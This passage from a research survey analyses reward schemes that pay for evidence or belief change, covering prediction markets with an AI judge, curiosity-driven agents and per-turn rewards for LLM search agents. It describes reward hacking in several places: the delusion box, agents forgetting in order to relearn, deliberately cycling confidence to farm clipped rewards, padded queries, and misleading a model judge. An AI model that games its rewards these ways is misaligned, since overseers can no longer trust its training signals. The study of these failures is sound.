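where *new* and *old* are the probabilities that the two forecasts gave to the eventual winner. Both logarithms are negative or zero, so a smaller b_new increases the payment.

Suppose the forecast is 50% and a trader's evidence reduces b from $100 to $80. If the trader leaves the forecast unchanged, they receive $20 whoever wins. At a forecast of 90%, they would receive $9.40 on average for the same evidence. The average payment is the fall in b times the entropy of the trader's forecast, so the same fall in b pays most when the forecast is most uncertain. The opening value of b still sets the operator's largest possible loss.

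In the version with an automatic dealer, lowering b also moves the price, even if nobody buys anything. If A is at 80% and b falls from $100 to $80, the dealer's price for A rises to 85%. This happens even if the new evidence favours B, so the price is misleading until somebody trades on that evidence.

When the market waits for an outside answer, submitting evidence doesn't affect who wins. Each good piece of evidence adds to the payment, so a trader who isn't already certain should submit everything. But the proof treats each trader's visit separately. A trader who plans to return may still prefer to withhold evidence, because disclosing it informs rivals and reduces b for later trades.

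When the market settles itself, the payment for evidence competes with the profit from influencing the lottery. The table continues the example with ten questions, assuming the forecast starts at 50%, b starts at $100, and each question reduces b by $1.

| Temperature | A's chance if the trader submits all ten | A's chance if the trader submits six | Average payment for all ten | Average payment for six | A's chance if only A answers all 100 correctly |
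|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 59.9% | 76.9% | $12.50 | $26.60 | nearly 100% |
| 0.2 | 52.5% | 57.4% | $10.20 | $7.50 | 99.3% |
| 1 | 50.5% | 51.5% | $10.00 | $6.10 | 73.1% |

Hiding four questions doubles the trader's payment at the lowest temperature but costs the trader money at the other two. Full disclosure still isn't strictly best in every case, because the trader always has some influence on the lottery. The theorem guarantees only that, for any small amount ε, some temperature keeps the gain from withholding below ε.

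A high temperature makes the official result less meaningful. At a temperature of 1, a model that gets every question wrong wins more than a quarter of the time against one that gets them all right. *Evidence Markets* argues that whoever posed the question can ignore the lottery and look at the scores. The lottery then only determines the traders' pay, and their forecasts are about its result rather than about which model is better.

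### Forged evidence and a judge that traders can challenge

Traders might also submit test questions with wrong answers. The paper suggests measuring a question's value by dividing the number of models that get it wrong by the number that get it right. With ten models, a question has a value of 9 if only one answers correctly and 1 if five do. If a false answer matched only one model's mistake, the question would have the highest possible value and would also count as a win for that model.

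The guarantees of peer prediction require reviewers with no other interest in the result, but the people reviewing such evidence may be traders. A trader who has bet on A wants to approve only evidence that favours A, while one who hasn't traded yet wants to reject all evidence, because approved evidence reduces b. If b falls from $100 to $80, a trader who can raise the forecast from 50% to an honest 80% expects to earn $22.20 instead of $27.80. Paying reviewers enough to outweigh these interests could be very expensive.

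In the paper, a language model does this job instead. The model accepts or rejects each submission and gives its reasons. Traders then have a limited time to bid for the right to challenge the decision by offering to stake money. The highest bidder writes a counterargument, and the model decides again based on the whole exchange. A successful challenger gets the stake back plus a small reward, and an unsuccessful one loses it.

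The paper argues that traders without good grounds won't challenge, because they have nothing to gain. With a stake of $50 and a reward of $10, a challenge is profitable on its own only if the chance of winning is above 83%. But for a trader whose bets would gain $200 from a reversal, a 19% chance is enough, whether the original decision was right or wrong. The stake therefore discourages idle challenges more than self-interested ones, and the system still depends on a judge that is hard to mislead. The paper acknowledges that the judge remains a central point of failure and says better models should reduce the problem.

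For markets that wait for an outside answer, the paper suggests a simpler check. The judge forecasts the outcome before and after reading the evidence, and the divergence between the two forecasts measures the evidence's quality. A competent judge should ignore irrelevant, false or repeated material, but this measure again rewards changing the judge's beliefs.

Suppose the judge takes the surveyor's eight findings about the house at face value. They score 0.85 bits if it gets them all at once, but 2.39 bits if it gets the two unfavourable findings first and the six favourable ones afterwards. The bill can't grow without limit, because b can't fall below zero. But a trader who chooses the order well can take more of the money available for evidence and leave less for whoever comes next. *Evidence Markets* reports no experiments, so nobody has yet tested how traders or judges would behave under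 either check.

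## Curious agents paid for surprise or for learning

Unlike traders and reviewers, who earn money by changing someone else's beliefs, a curious software agent works on its own. Its predictor forecasts what it will see next. The agent chooses which observations to collect and earns reward when an observation is surprising given the forecast or improves the predictor. Nobody checks this reward against an outcome or another person's report.

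Researchers use such rewards because ordinary ones can be too rare to learn from. In *reinforcement learning*, an agent tries actions and repeats those that earned reward, so it learns nothing until it finds a reward. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) tested agents in a nine-room maze with a single reward in the room furthest from the start. Agents trained on that reward alone never reached it. Agents that were also rewarded for curiosity typically learned to reach it every time. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (Belikov, 2026) calls a reward *intrinsic* if it depends only on what the agent observes during its lifetime.

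### Prediction error as a reward

Burda and colleagues rewarded the surprise of the next observation,

r = −log p(φ(xₜ₊₁) | xₜ, aₜ),

where xₜ is the picture the agent sees at step t, aₜ is the action it takes, and φ is a neural network that reduces a picture to a shorter list of numbers. They measured surprise by the squared distance between the predicted list and the actual one. The predictor trains on everything the agent sees, so a familiar place gradually stops paying and the agent has to look elsewhere.

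They tested this in 54 games and simulations, without showing the agents any score or telling them when a game had ended. Curious agents outscored random play in 70% or 75% of the 48 Atari games, depending on the choice of φ. One agent discovered 11 levels of Super Mario Bros. In Breakout, where a ball knocks bricks out of a wall, each hit leaves a more complicated pattern, so a curious agent keeps hitting bricks. It also avoids losing its last life, because losing it brings back the full wall, which the agent has seen many times.

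Burda and colleagues suspect that curiosity works well in games because designers place new sights along the route to a high score. In a few games, the curious agents did worse than random play.

### The noisy television

If the next outcome is random, even a perfect predictor makes errors, and an agent rewarded for surprise gets an expected reward equal to the entropy of the outcome. A television that jumps to one of 32 equally likely channels whenever the agent presses a button gives it 5 bits of reward per press forever, while a new room gives reward only until the predictor has learned it.

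Burda and colleagues had not seen this problem in their games, so they added a television to the maze and gave the agent an action that changed the channel. The television drastically slowed learning, although some agents still learned to reach the goal consistently in long runs. The effect doesn't require real randomness, because an orderly process can look just as random to a predictor that is too simple or an agent that sees only part of its surroundings.

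An agent can press any of three buttons. The first lights a lamp that is either always red or always green, with equal probability. The second reads a sensor that reports whether a hidden switch is on or off. Both positions are equally likely, and the sensor is right 80% of the time. The third tosses a fair coin. The table gives the expected totals, in bits, for ten presses of each button.

| Button | Surprise | Information about the world | Noise |
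|---|---|---|---|
| Lamp | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Sensor | 8.15 | 0.93 | 7.22 |
| Coin | 10 | 0 | 10 |

An agent that earns reward for surprise presses the third button, where it learns nothing. The columns add up because, for a Bayesian,

H(observations) = I(observations; world) + H(observations | world).

*Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) uses the standard names for the two parts. *Epistemic* uncertainty comes from the agent's ignorance, and more data can reduce it. *Aleatoric* uncertainty is noise in the world that more data cannot remove.

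### Learning progress

In 1991, Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed rewarding the *improvement* of the predictor instead of its error. His later version, *compression progress*, treats learning as finding a shorter description of everything the agent has seen. Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, write the reward as

rₜ = C(mₜ₋₁, hₜ) − C(mₜ, hₜ),

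where hₜ is the history so far, mₜ₋₁ and mₜ are the models before and after the update, and C is the number of bits needed to describe the history with a given model. The formula tests both models on the same history, so a new observation doesn't earn anything merely by being hard to describe.

Suppose the agent has stored 100 digits that alternate between 0 and 1. A model that treats them as coin tosses needs 100 bits to describe them. If an update lets the model use the pattern to describe them in 15 bits, the agent receives a one-time reward of 85 bits. If the digits really came from coin tosses, no update is likely to shorten the description by much, and the agent receives almost no reward.

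Compression progress removes most of the reward for static, but an easily compressed pattern may reveal nothing about how the world works. Viteri and colleagues describe two buttons. One shows an unknown bit that determines which of two worlds is real, and the other shows the result of a single coin toss. Whichever button the agent presses first, the digit it shows then repeats forever. Either way, the history contains only the agent's button presses and one repeated digit, so a compressor with no information about which button reveals the bit can't assign more reward for pressing it. They prove that, for any such compressor, one of the two ways of assigning the buttons lets an agent earn the highest possible total reward without ever learning the bit.

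### Information gain about the environment

A more direct reward pays for what the agent learns about which world it is in. Dennis Lindley proposed measuring the value of an experiment this way in 1956. The agent keeps a list of possible environments with a probability for each, and updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule. If w is the whole set of probabilities, the reward for a step is

H(w before) − H(w after).

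Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *Universal knowledge-seeking agents for stochastic environments*, study an idealised agent that maximises this quantity. They show that it doesn't treat noise as information, avoids actions that lead into inescapable traps, and learns to predict the consequences of actions it doesn't take.

Laurent Orseau's earlier knowledge-seeking agents looked for histories to which they had assigned low probability. In a world without randomness, this is much the same as seeking to learn, because only ignorance can make an observation improbable. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) notes that in random worlds, noise distracts these agents from working out which environment they are in.

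Aslanides, Leike and Hutter (2017), in *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, compared the two kinds of agent in small mazes. One square held a dispenser that gave a reward 75% of the time, and the agents knew the layout but not where the dispenser was. Once they had found it, its random rewards were the only thing they couldn't predict. The surprise-seeking agents stayed beside it, while the information-seeking agent, with nothing more to learn, wandered at random. When the agents didn't know the layout either, the information-seeking agent explored considerably more than the others. In one run it found the dispenser early, ignored it, and had discovered over 90% of the maze by step 440.

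Listing every possible environment exactly quickly becomes impractical. A six-by-six grid in which each square is one of two types already has about 70 billion possible layouts, so Aslanides and colleagues had to use a simplified model that treats each square separately. Their agents planned only six steps ahead.

### Separating noise from ignorance in practice

Agents that learn from images need estimates instead of an exact calculation. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) aims to measure what an agent can still learn, excluding noise, because a reward for prediction error may keep sending the agent back to places it already understands. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* returns to learning progress. It also distinguishes a television that is already on from one that the agent turns on by pressing a button. The agent can look away from the first, but it can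 use the second to produce noise at any time.

*Principled Direction-Free Intrinsic Motivation through Model-Free Epistemic Free-Energy Estimators* (2026) adds a penalty for noise. With simpler symbols, its reward is

r = E − λ log(1 + max(0, A − αF) / σ²),

where E estimates how much the agent can learn at its current position, A estimates the noise there, and F estimates how much it could learn within the next few steps. The designer chooses the constants λ, α and σ². Set all three to 1 and use natural logarithms. A screen of static with A = 7 and nothing to learn nearby earns −2.1. A flickering corridor with the same noise earns zero if it leads to unexplored rooms with F = 7, so the agent has no reason to avoid walking through it.

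The penalty works only as well as the estimates it relies on. If the predictor can't represent the pattern behind a scrambled broadcast, it treats the pattern as noise, and the agent avoids something a better predictor could have learned. If noise is misclassified as learnable, the agent is again rewarded for watching the television.

### An alarm and a random display

Viteri and colleagues show with one small machine that some of these rewards would make an agent explore badly, even if it could calculate them all exactly and find the best plan for each.

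The machine has an alarm that either rings once, after an unknown delay, or never rings. At startup the agent must choose a permanent mode. *Inspection* reveals whether the alarm will ever ring, and then the display goes dark. *Play* doesn't reveal this but keeps the display running, where the agent's buttons set a digit and a coin toss sets the colour. The agent already knows how the display works, so it has nothing to learn from it. Steps at which the display can change alternate with steps at which the alarm can ring, and the agent observes the alarm in both modes. The agent initially assigns a 50% chance to the alarm never ringing, 25% to its ringing at the first opportunity, 12.5% to its ringing at the second, and so on.

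Viteri and colleagues compare the modes by asking whether someone could use one agent's record to fake the record another agent would have collected. The forger may toss coins but doesn't know which world is real, and the fake has to be accurate in every possible world.

Inspecting is strictly better exploration than playing, because an inspecting agent's record is enough to simulate a playing agent's, but not the reverse. To simulate the playing agent's record, we copy the alarm observations and toss coins for the colours. To simulate the inspecting agent's record, we would need the startup answer. After any finite silence, the alarm might still ring later or might never ring, so we can do no better than guess that answer, with a 50% chance of error.

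| Expected reward | Inspection | Play |
|---|---|---|
| Surprise at startup | 2 bits | 2 bits |
| Surprise at each display step | 0 | 1 bit |
| Surprise at the first alarm step | 0.5 bits | 0.81 bits |
| Count bonus over 64 steps | about 16 | about 24 |
| Empowerment, long-run average per step | 0 | 0.5 bits |
| Information gained at startup | 1 bit | 0 |

An agent that maximises surprise always chooses to play, however heavily it discounts later rewards. The random colour gives it one bit of surprise each time. The alarm also gives the player more surprise over the whole run than it gives the inspector, 2 bits rather than 1, because the player doesn't know whether to expect it. Asking the startup question would make later observations easier to predict, so an agent rewarded for surprise does better to stay uncertain.

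The count bonus is 1/√(n + 1) for an observation the agent has already seen n times. After inspection, almost every observation is a blank screen or a silent alarm, which count as the same observation. The running display produces more varied observations. Viteri and colleagues prove that the best plan skips inspection whenever the agent sums this bonus over at least 64 steps.

*Empowerment* measures how much an agent's actions can influence what it will see. It is defined as the greatest possible mutual information between the agent's choice of action and a later observation. In Belikov's example, an agent that can move in four directions from a square on a grid has 2 bits of empowerment. In the alarm machine, choosing the digit on a live display is worth one bit, so empowerment also favours play, even though the agent already understands the display.

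Rewarding information gain favours inspection if the agent discounts later rewards or stops counting them at a deadline. The agent is guaranteed to learn to predict the results of actions it hasn't tried, but Orseau and colleagues consider only what it could still do from where it is. Viteri and colleagues also count opportunities that the agent has already lost, such as the answer at startup.

### Three bits that pay more than four

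The information-gain reward is one of several that pay for changes in the agent's beliefs about which world is real. Let q(Q) be the probability of world Q before an observation and p(Q) its probability afterwards. Viteri and colleagues compare four such rewards:

- Information gain: Σ p(Q) log₂(p(Q)/q(Q))
- Brier gain: Σ (p(Q) − q(Q))²
- Hellinger movement: Σ (√p(Q) − √q(Q))²
- Absolute movement: Σ |p(Q) − q(Q)|

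All four choose inspection in the alarm machine when the agent discounts later rewards. Their choices differ in a second example. The agent doesn't know a four-bit code, so there are sixteen equally likely worlds. One button reveals the whole code at once. Another reveals the first three bits one at a time and never reveals the fourth. The agent can't switch buttons after its first press.

| Reward, without discounting | All four bits at once | Three bits, one at a time |
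|---|---|---|
| Information gain | 4 | 3 |
| Brier gain | 0.94 | 0.44 |
| Hellinger movement | 1.50 | 1.76 |
| Absolute movement | 1.88 | 3 |

Under absolute movement, revealing the whole code raises the probability of one world from 1/16 to 1 and lowers the other fifteen from 1/16 to 0, which earns the agent 15/16 + 15/16 = 1.875. Revealing only the first bit raises eight worlds from 1/16 to 1/8 and lowers the other eight to 0, which earns 1. The second and third bits also earn 1 each, for a total of 3. A single observation can never earn more than 2, so the agent does better to learn in stages, even if it never learns the last bit. The surveyor whose client paid for distance had the same reason to release findings one by one.

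Information gain and Brier gain don't reward the slower route because, on average, they telescope like the payments in Hanson's market.

For the other two, the agent's choice depends on how much it discounts later rewards. If each step's reward counts for a fixed fraction of the previous step's, absolute movement favours the three separate bits when that fraction is above about 0.56, and Hellinger movement does when it is above about 0.85. A myopic agent, which considers only the immediate reward, would press the button that reveals everything.

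### Finitely and infinitely many worlds

Viteri and colleagues base a theorem on this cancellation. Suppose there are finitely many possible worlds, actions and observations, and the agent initially gives every world a nonzero probability. Let Ψ be a continuous, strictly convex function of the agent's beliefs, meaning its value at an average of two different beliefs is below the average of its values at those beliefs. The agent's reward for each observation is the rise in Ψ, and rewards are summed without discounting. Then a plan that explores strictly better than another earns strictly more on average. Information gain uses Ψ = Σ p log₂ p, and Brier gain uses Ψ = Σ p².

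The theorem holds because a poorer record leaves the agent with beliefs that are averages of those it would have had with the richer one. Since Ψ is strictly convex, this averaging lowers the reward. If two plans earn almost the same, a forger can rebuild the richer record from the poorer one with a small average error ε. The error in any one world is then at most ε/a, where a is the starting probability of the least likely world. With sixteen equally likely worlds, for example, an average error of 0.1% means an error of at most 1.6% in any one world.

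With infinitely many worlds, there may be no smallest probability, and this argument fails. For example, if the alarm could ring after any number of steps and there is no discounting, every plan earns 2 bits of information gain. The inspector earns 1 bit at startup and 1 bit from watching the alarm, while the player earns both bits from watching. The plans also tie on Brier gain, at 2/3. A maximiser may therefore skip inspection.

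How serious this is depends on how much one trusts the agent's starting beliefs. After ten silent opportunities, the player gives the alarm only about a 0.1% chance of still ringing, so by its own estimate it has lost very little by not asking. But if the alarm will in fact ring at the twentieth opportunity, the player is confidently wrong, which fails the standard of Viteri and colleagues, who require good evidence in every possible world. Their standard makes most sense when a rare world matters a great deal or when nobody is sure that the prior is right. Discounting restores the preference for inspection, because the inspector learns sooner.

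For information gain, Viteri and colleagues extend the result to some infinite collections of worlds: those in which every world has positive probability, the starting entropy is finite, and every sequence of worlds has a subsequence that converges to a world in the collection. The alarm machine fails the last condition. As the delay grows, its worlds approach one in which the ring that should follow inspection never comes, and the collection doesn't include that world.

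They also construct a score that rewards every strict improvement in exploration for any collection of worlds. It subtracts a weighted sum of the errors a forger would make in imitating other plans. No algorithm can calculate such a score in general. A study of 22 small sets of worlds compared plans that minimised the average forging error over three steps with plans based on Brier gain. The forging-error plans gave more accurate imitations of four-step records in 18 sets, tied in two and did worse in two. An earlier test produced no wins over Brier gain, so the score's practical advantage remains uncertain. All of these results concern the best possible plan for each reward, not what an agent would learn through training.

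### Feeding oneself false observations

So far, the agent could choose where to look but could not change what it saw. *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) describes a hypothetical *delusion box* between the world and the agent's senses. With each action, the agent can send the box a program that rewrites the next observation before it arrives. The box represents any shortcut a capable agent might use to tamper with its own inputs.

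They consider four idealised agents with unlimited computing power:

- The *reward-seeker* receives its reward as part of what it observes, so it programs the box to show the maximum every time.
- The *goal-seeker* has to see a particular result, and it uses the box when faking that result takes fewer steps than achieving it.
- The *prediction-seeker* earns a point for each correct forecast and programs the box to show something easy to predict.
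- The *knowledge-seeker* tries to reach a history to which it gave a low probability, and it has no lasting use for the box.

The reward-seeker needn't be sure that the box exists. Ring and Orseau show that if it expects an average reward of r per step without the box, on a scale from 0 to 1, it will start using the box by the time its confidence that the box exists exceeds 1/(2 − r). When r is 0.5, that threshold is 67%.

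The knowledge-seeker gains little from the box because it wrote the box's program. The false observations can't help it rule out possible worlds, and they hide the real observations that could. Ring and Orseau conclude that such an agent may be the best design for an artificial general intelligence.

That conclusion assumes the agent can work out whatever the box will do, but a trained predictor can't always do so. An agent rewarded for prediction error could load the box with a number generator whose output is too complicated for its predictor, which would turn the box into a private noisy television. An agent rewarded for learning progress could show itself an endless supply of simple puzzles, provided its predictor doesn't know the program. Even a reward for information gain fails if the agent updates on false observations as though they came from the world. This is the coin-flip fraud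 from the first section, with the agent deceiving itself. An exact Bayesian agent that accounts for its own programs would learn nothing from such observations, so it would earn no reward for them.

Ring and Orseau offer arguments about ideal agents and didn't train any. The television in Burda and colleagues' maze comes closest to an experimental test of their arguments, since the agent could produce unpredictable pictures. But those pictures were really on the screen, so the agent was still observing its actual surroundings.

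### Forgetting in order to learn again

An agent could also damage its predictor and then earn reward for repairing it. Neural networks often lose old skills when they train on new material, so an agent that chooses its own experience has some influence over what its predictor forgets.

Suppose the predictor's error in one room is 0.2. The agent stays away until the error rises to 0.8, then returns and brings it back to 0.2. If the reward counts only improvements, the agent earns 0.6 and can repeat the cycle indefinitely. If the reward also penalizes deterioration, the agent loses 0.6 before it earns 0.6, and discounting makes the cycle a net loss. The penalty works only if the designer measures the deterioration. If the designer tests the predictor only on recent experience, the penalty won't include what the predictor forgets about the first room while the agent studies a second room. The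 agent could then earn reward forever by walking back and forth between them.

Schmidhuber's formula protects against this in its ideal form. It compares the old and new models on the complete history, and an ideal learner changes its model only if the new one describes that history better. A program that stores only part of the history lacks this protection.

A reward for prediction error directly rewards forgetting, since familiar rooms become surprising again before the predictor has relearned anything. With information gain, the formula matters because the fall in entropy and the divergence between new and old beliefs no longer match on average when the predictor forgets. Suppose the predictor is 99% sure of an answer, falls back to 50%, and then returns to 99%. A reward for the fall in entropy is -0.92 bits for forgetting and +0.92 bits for relearning, a total of zero. A reward for divergence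 is 2.33 bits for forgetting and another 0.92 bits for relearning. Rewards for absolute or Hellinger movement are also positive in both directions.

An exact Bayesian with a complete memory can't use this trick, because its beliefs always reflect everything it has seen. Its expected information gain over a lifetime can't exceed the entropy of its starting beliefs, which is 2 bits in the alarm machine and 4 bits for the code. For agents with ordinary neural networks, the danger follows from the formulas, but there seems to be no experiment in which a trained agent learned to spoil its own predictor to earn the reward.

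## Language-model agents paid for each gain in confidence

A curious agent earns reward for learning anything. Researchers who train language models to search the web or ask clarifying questions usually want the model to answer a particular question, and during training they already know the answer. They can therefore reward the model after each *turn* (one search or question and the reply to it) based on how much that turn raised the model's probability for the correct answer.

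The simpler method is to reward only the final answer. Many trainers use *Group Relative Policy Optimization* (GRPO), in which a model attempts the same question several times and learns from the attempts that score above the group's average. If every attempt gets the same score, the model learns nothing. *InfoPO* (Kong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports identical scores in 31% and 38% of groups early in training on two benchmarks, and in 76% on a third with long customer-service tasks. A reward for each turn gives the attempts different scores even when they all fail.

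### The model as a market

Suppose a search agent has to find the year a bridge opened, and the trainer knows it was 1932. At first, the model gives 1932 a probability of 2%. The first search raises this to 10%, the second returns a misleading page that lowers it to 5%, and the third raises it to 80%. The table shows three ways of rewarding the agent for these changes, calculated with natural logarithms.

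| Turn | Probability of 1932 | Change in log-probability | Same, with falls counted as zero | Change in probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First search | 2% to 10% | 1.61 | 1.61 | 0.08 |
| Second search | 10% to 5% | −0.69 | 0 | −0.05 |
| Third search | 5% to 80% | 2.77 | 2.77 | 0.75 |
| Total | 2% to 80% | 3.69 | 4.38 | 0.78 |

Paying for the change in log-probability is Hanson's logarithmic rule with b set to 1. The model's belief is the market price, each search is a trade, and the known answer settles the market. When the payments are added up, the intermediate beliefs cancel, so the total depends only on the first and last beliefs.

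This reward measures a gain in accuracy, because it scores the belief against the truth, though researchers often call it "information gain". Accuracy gain and information gain are equal on average only if the model's probabilities are reliable. In a footnote to *IG-Search*, Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that their measure is a log-likelihood ratio and not Shannon's information gain.

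In Hanson's market, traders choose which forecast to post. Here the trainer reads the forecast directly from the model, so the agent can change the forecast only by changing the transcript, which includes the agent's own reasoning. The logarithmic reward discourages the agent from using that reasoning to become overconfident. Suppose two candidate answers remain, and the agent is rightly 60% confident in one. If it writes a persuasive paragraph that raises its confidence to 95% without new evidence, it gains 0.46 when that answer is correct and loses 2.08 when it is wrong, an average loss of 0.56.

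*Information Gain-based Policy Optimization* (IGPO; Wang, Dai and colleagues, 2025) instead rewards the agent for the change in probability. These rewards also telescope, but they follow the improper rule from the first section, which rewards forecasters with the probability they gave to the actual outcome. Under this rule, the same paragraph gets an average reward of 0.07, so the agent has a small incentive to become overconfident. IGPO also rewards the final answer, which may outweigh this incentive.

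IGPO compares the reward for each turn with the rewards for all turns in the group. Chen, Zong and colleagues (2026) argue in *A²TGPO* that early and late searches aren't comparable, because a good first search leaves less for later ones to find. They instead compare each search only with searches at the same position in other attempts. This is fairer to late searches, but it could encourage unnecessary ones. A fourth search that adds nothing gets positive credit if the fourth searches in other attempts made the model less confident in the right answer.

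### Learning to play Twenty Questions

In *Intrinsic Credit Assignment for Long Horizon Interaction*, Auzina, Strüber and colleagues (2026) used a method they call ΔBelief-RL to train two Qwen3 models, with 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters, to play Twenty Questions. A larger Qwen3 model is given a secret word and answers yes or no, and the agent wins if it names the word within 20 questions. After each answer, the trainer measures the probability the agent assigns to the secret word.

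The researchers first checked that this probability reflects progress. They had Qwen3 models read games played by DeepSeek-V3.2. The probability that the Qwen3 models gave the secret word rose as each game went on, and rose faster in games that DeepSeek won. In a second test, an agent drafted eight questions each turn, and the researchers used the one that raised the probability most. This also improved the success rate, but the method works only when someone already knows the word.

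Both models then learned from example games before reinforcement learning began. The table compares their success rates on new words with those of models trained with StarPO, a version of GRPO that rewards whole games.

| Training | 1.7 billion parameters | 4 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Example games only | 10.0% | 13.3% |
| Example games, then StarPO | 16.5% | 24.4% |
| Example games, then ΔBelief-RL | 24.8% | 33.7% |

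Elsewhere in the paper, the larger ΔBelief-RL model's win rate is 35.7%. DeepSeek-V3.2, which has about 670 billion parameters but no special training for the game, won 14.4% of the time.

The models also did better on tasks they hadn't trained on. The larger ΔBelief-RL model beat its StarPO counterpart by 28.5 percentage points in a murder mystery and by 11 points in a customer-service test. The belief reward may not explain the whole gain, because ΔBelief-RL also assigns credit to each turn separately, while StarPO gives every turn in a game the same credit. After reinforcement learning, the 1.7-billion-parameter agent's success rate had more than doubled, but its belief in the secret word rose no faster than before.

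The game also has a loophole, because the judge ends it with a win if a question merely mentions the secret word. In the paper's two sample games for the word "honeycrisp", each agent won with a question that listed Honeycrisp among several kinds of apple. Success rates may therefore partly measure how many guesses an agent can fit into one question.

A weight of 0.1 on the belief reward worked best, and training collapsed at 0.5 or more. The logarithm of the agent's belief can change by as much as 24 in a single turn. At a weight of 0.5, the belief reward for one turn can therefore reach 12, six times the reward of 2 for winning. At a weight of 0.1, it is at most 2.4.

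### Paying for rises without charging for falls

ΔBelief-RL rewards the agent when its belief in the secret word rises but does not penalize it when that belief falls. In the bridge example, this raises the total reward from 3.69 to 4.38 because the 0.69 loss from the misleading page is not subtracted.

An agent could exploit the clipping by lowering its belief on purpose. If its belief goes from 0.2 to 0.1 and back, the unclipped rewards are −log 2 and +log 2, which sum to zero. The clipped rewards sum to log 2, or about 0.69, and the agent can earn this again by repeating the cycle.

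Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell analysed this problem in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (1999). They describe a simulated bicycle that earned reward for moving towards a goal and lost nothing for moving away, so it learned to ride in circles. Their solution, *potential-based reward shaping*, gives every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and pays a bonus of

γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state),

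where γ is the factor by which the agent discounts each later step. The discounted bonuses telescope too. If the potential is zero at the end, their total depends only on the starting state, so they can't change which behaviour is best.

Without clipping and discounting, the ΔBelief reward has this form, with the weighted logarithm of the agent's belief as the potential. The potential isn't zero at the end, so the reward still favours agents that finish more confident in the right word, but an agent whose belief rises and falls back to where it started earns nothing in total. Clipping lets the agent earn reward from such cycles, and also from the persuasive paragraph. The agent still gains 0.46 in the 60% of cases where it is right, but now loses nothing in the others, so it earns 0.28 on average.

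Clipping nevertheless trained best when Auzina and colleagues compared it with four alternatives. One of these was the plain reward, whose large negative values often overwhelmed the reward for winning. Liang and colleagues had a similar problem with search agents. When they counted negative values in full, the agent learned to avoid searching, and average accuracy was 39.1%, compared with 43.0% when they reduced those values to a tenth. Ignoring negative values also did worse than reducing them to a tenth.

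Several features of ΔBelief-RL discourage cycling. The agent apparently loses 0.05 in reward each turn, so halving its belief and then restoring it would lose 0.10 over two turns and gain only 0.07 at a weight of 0.1. To break even, the agent would have to cut its belief by a factor of about 2.7 before restoring it. It also receives a penalty of 1 for repeating a question, and it may run out of turns before finding the word.

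The learning method gives further protection because it credits each turn only with that turn's own belief reward. A question that lowers the agent's belief gets no credit when the belief later recovers, so training is unlikely to reinforce it. The question would get some of that credit if a trainer combined clipping with IGPO's method, which also credits each turn with a discounted share of later rewards.

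The agent can still write a persuasive paragraph in the hope of raising the predictor's confidence, despite the turn penalty and this separate crediting. Any gain comes in the same turn, so the paragraph gets the credit, and the turn penalty is the same for every question, useful or not.

No published experiment appears to have found an agent deliberately lowering its confidence so that it could be rewarded for restoring it. Auzina and colleagues report that their agents asked fewer questions and repeated themselves less than agents trained with StarPO. But their largest trained agent had only 4 billion parameters, and a more capable one might find ways to lower and restore its confidence by enough to increase its reward.

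### Repeated searches and padded queries

The clearest sign of unnecessary searching comes from *Retrieval, Reward, and Training Protocols* (Zhao, Ding and colleagues, 2026), which compares search agents trained under the same conditions with several rewards. In tests of one eight-billion-parameter model, agents trained with IGPO made an average of 3.0 searches per question, and 40% of the documents they retrieved overlapped with earlier results. Agents rewarded only for the final answer averaged 2.0 searches, with 4% overlap.

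Zhao and colleagues explain that when the final answer earns little or no reward, the rewards for individual searches dominate training and push the agent to keep searching. IGPO penalizes falls in confidence, so this isn't the cycling described above. Much of the repetition may also result from the longer searches. When an untrained model wrote the next query from the same search histories, 36% of its results overlapped with earlier ones. The extra searches weren't obviously wasteful, since the IGPO agents answered 66% of these questions correctly and the outcome-only agents 64%.

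On the main benchmarks, rewarding only the final answer gave the best average accuracy in three of five combinations of model and search format. IGPO came close in one of these, with 49.1% against 49.5%, but scored only 29.7% against 45.5% with a model that had not been trained to follow instructions. Zhao and colleagues suggest that this model's probabilities were too unreliable to guide training. They also found that documents missing from the standard search collection lowered agents' scores by 2 to 6 points, more than the typical difference between rewards.

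Liang and colleagues divide the bonus for each search by the length of the query. When they removed this step as a test, every word in a query received the full bonus, so longer queries earned more reward. The agents began writing abnormally long queries, and accuracy was 40.8%, compared with 43.0% when the step was included.

### Choosing a scorer and a baseline

If the agent's own model measures its confidence, the measure changes as the agent learns. *CIGPO* (Dou, 2026) instead uses a frozen copy of the original model, which keeps the reward stable and reproducible. The frozen copy also prevents the agent from earning reward by forgetting an answer and relearning it, as a curious agent might. GRPO often needs such a copy anyway to stop the agent from drifting too far from its starting point.

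Dou's scorer receives only the question and the documents the agent has read. The agent can therefore increase its reward only by choosing documents that raise the scorer's probability for the correct answer, not by reasoning persuasively.

In Dou's experiment, a three-billion-parameter model chose which documents to read and then answered questions that required several facts. Under ordinary GRPO, its score rose to 0.430 on a scale from 0 to 1 and then fell to zero. All its answers had become badly formatted and received the same penalty, so the model had no better attempt to learn from. With a reward for each document, the score reached 0.518. Training compared only two attempts at a time, which makes ties more likely than in most training runs.

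Rewarding the agent for reading documents doesn't ensure that it uses them well. The average total gain was 4.06 for correct answers, 2.10 for well-formatted wrong answers, and 2.97 for badly formatted answers, which were useless.

Liang and colleagues try to isolate the value of what a search finds. Giving a model any document changes the length and structure of its input, which may affect its confidence even if the document is irrelevant. They therefore take the log-probability of the correct answer after the real search and subtract its average after three random sets of documents from other questions. In one example, the model has to name the father of the founder of experimental psychology. The log-probability of the correct answer is −1.82 with the real documents and −3.54 with random ones, so the reward for the search is 1.72.

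When the researchers compared real documents with no documents instead of the random baseline, average accuracy fell from 43.0% to 40.3%, the same as without any reward for individual searches. With the random baseline, the agent made 1.3 searches on simple questions and 2.4 on questions that needed several facts. A comparable agent without the search reward made 2.0 and 2.3, so rewarding each search doesn't necessarily lead to more searches.

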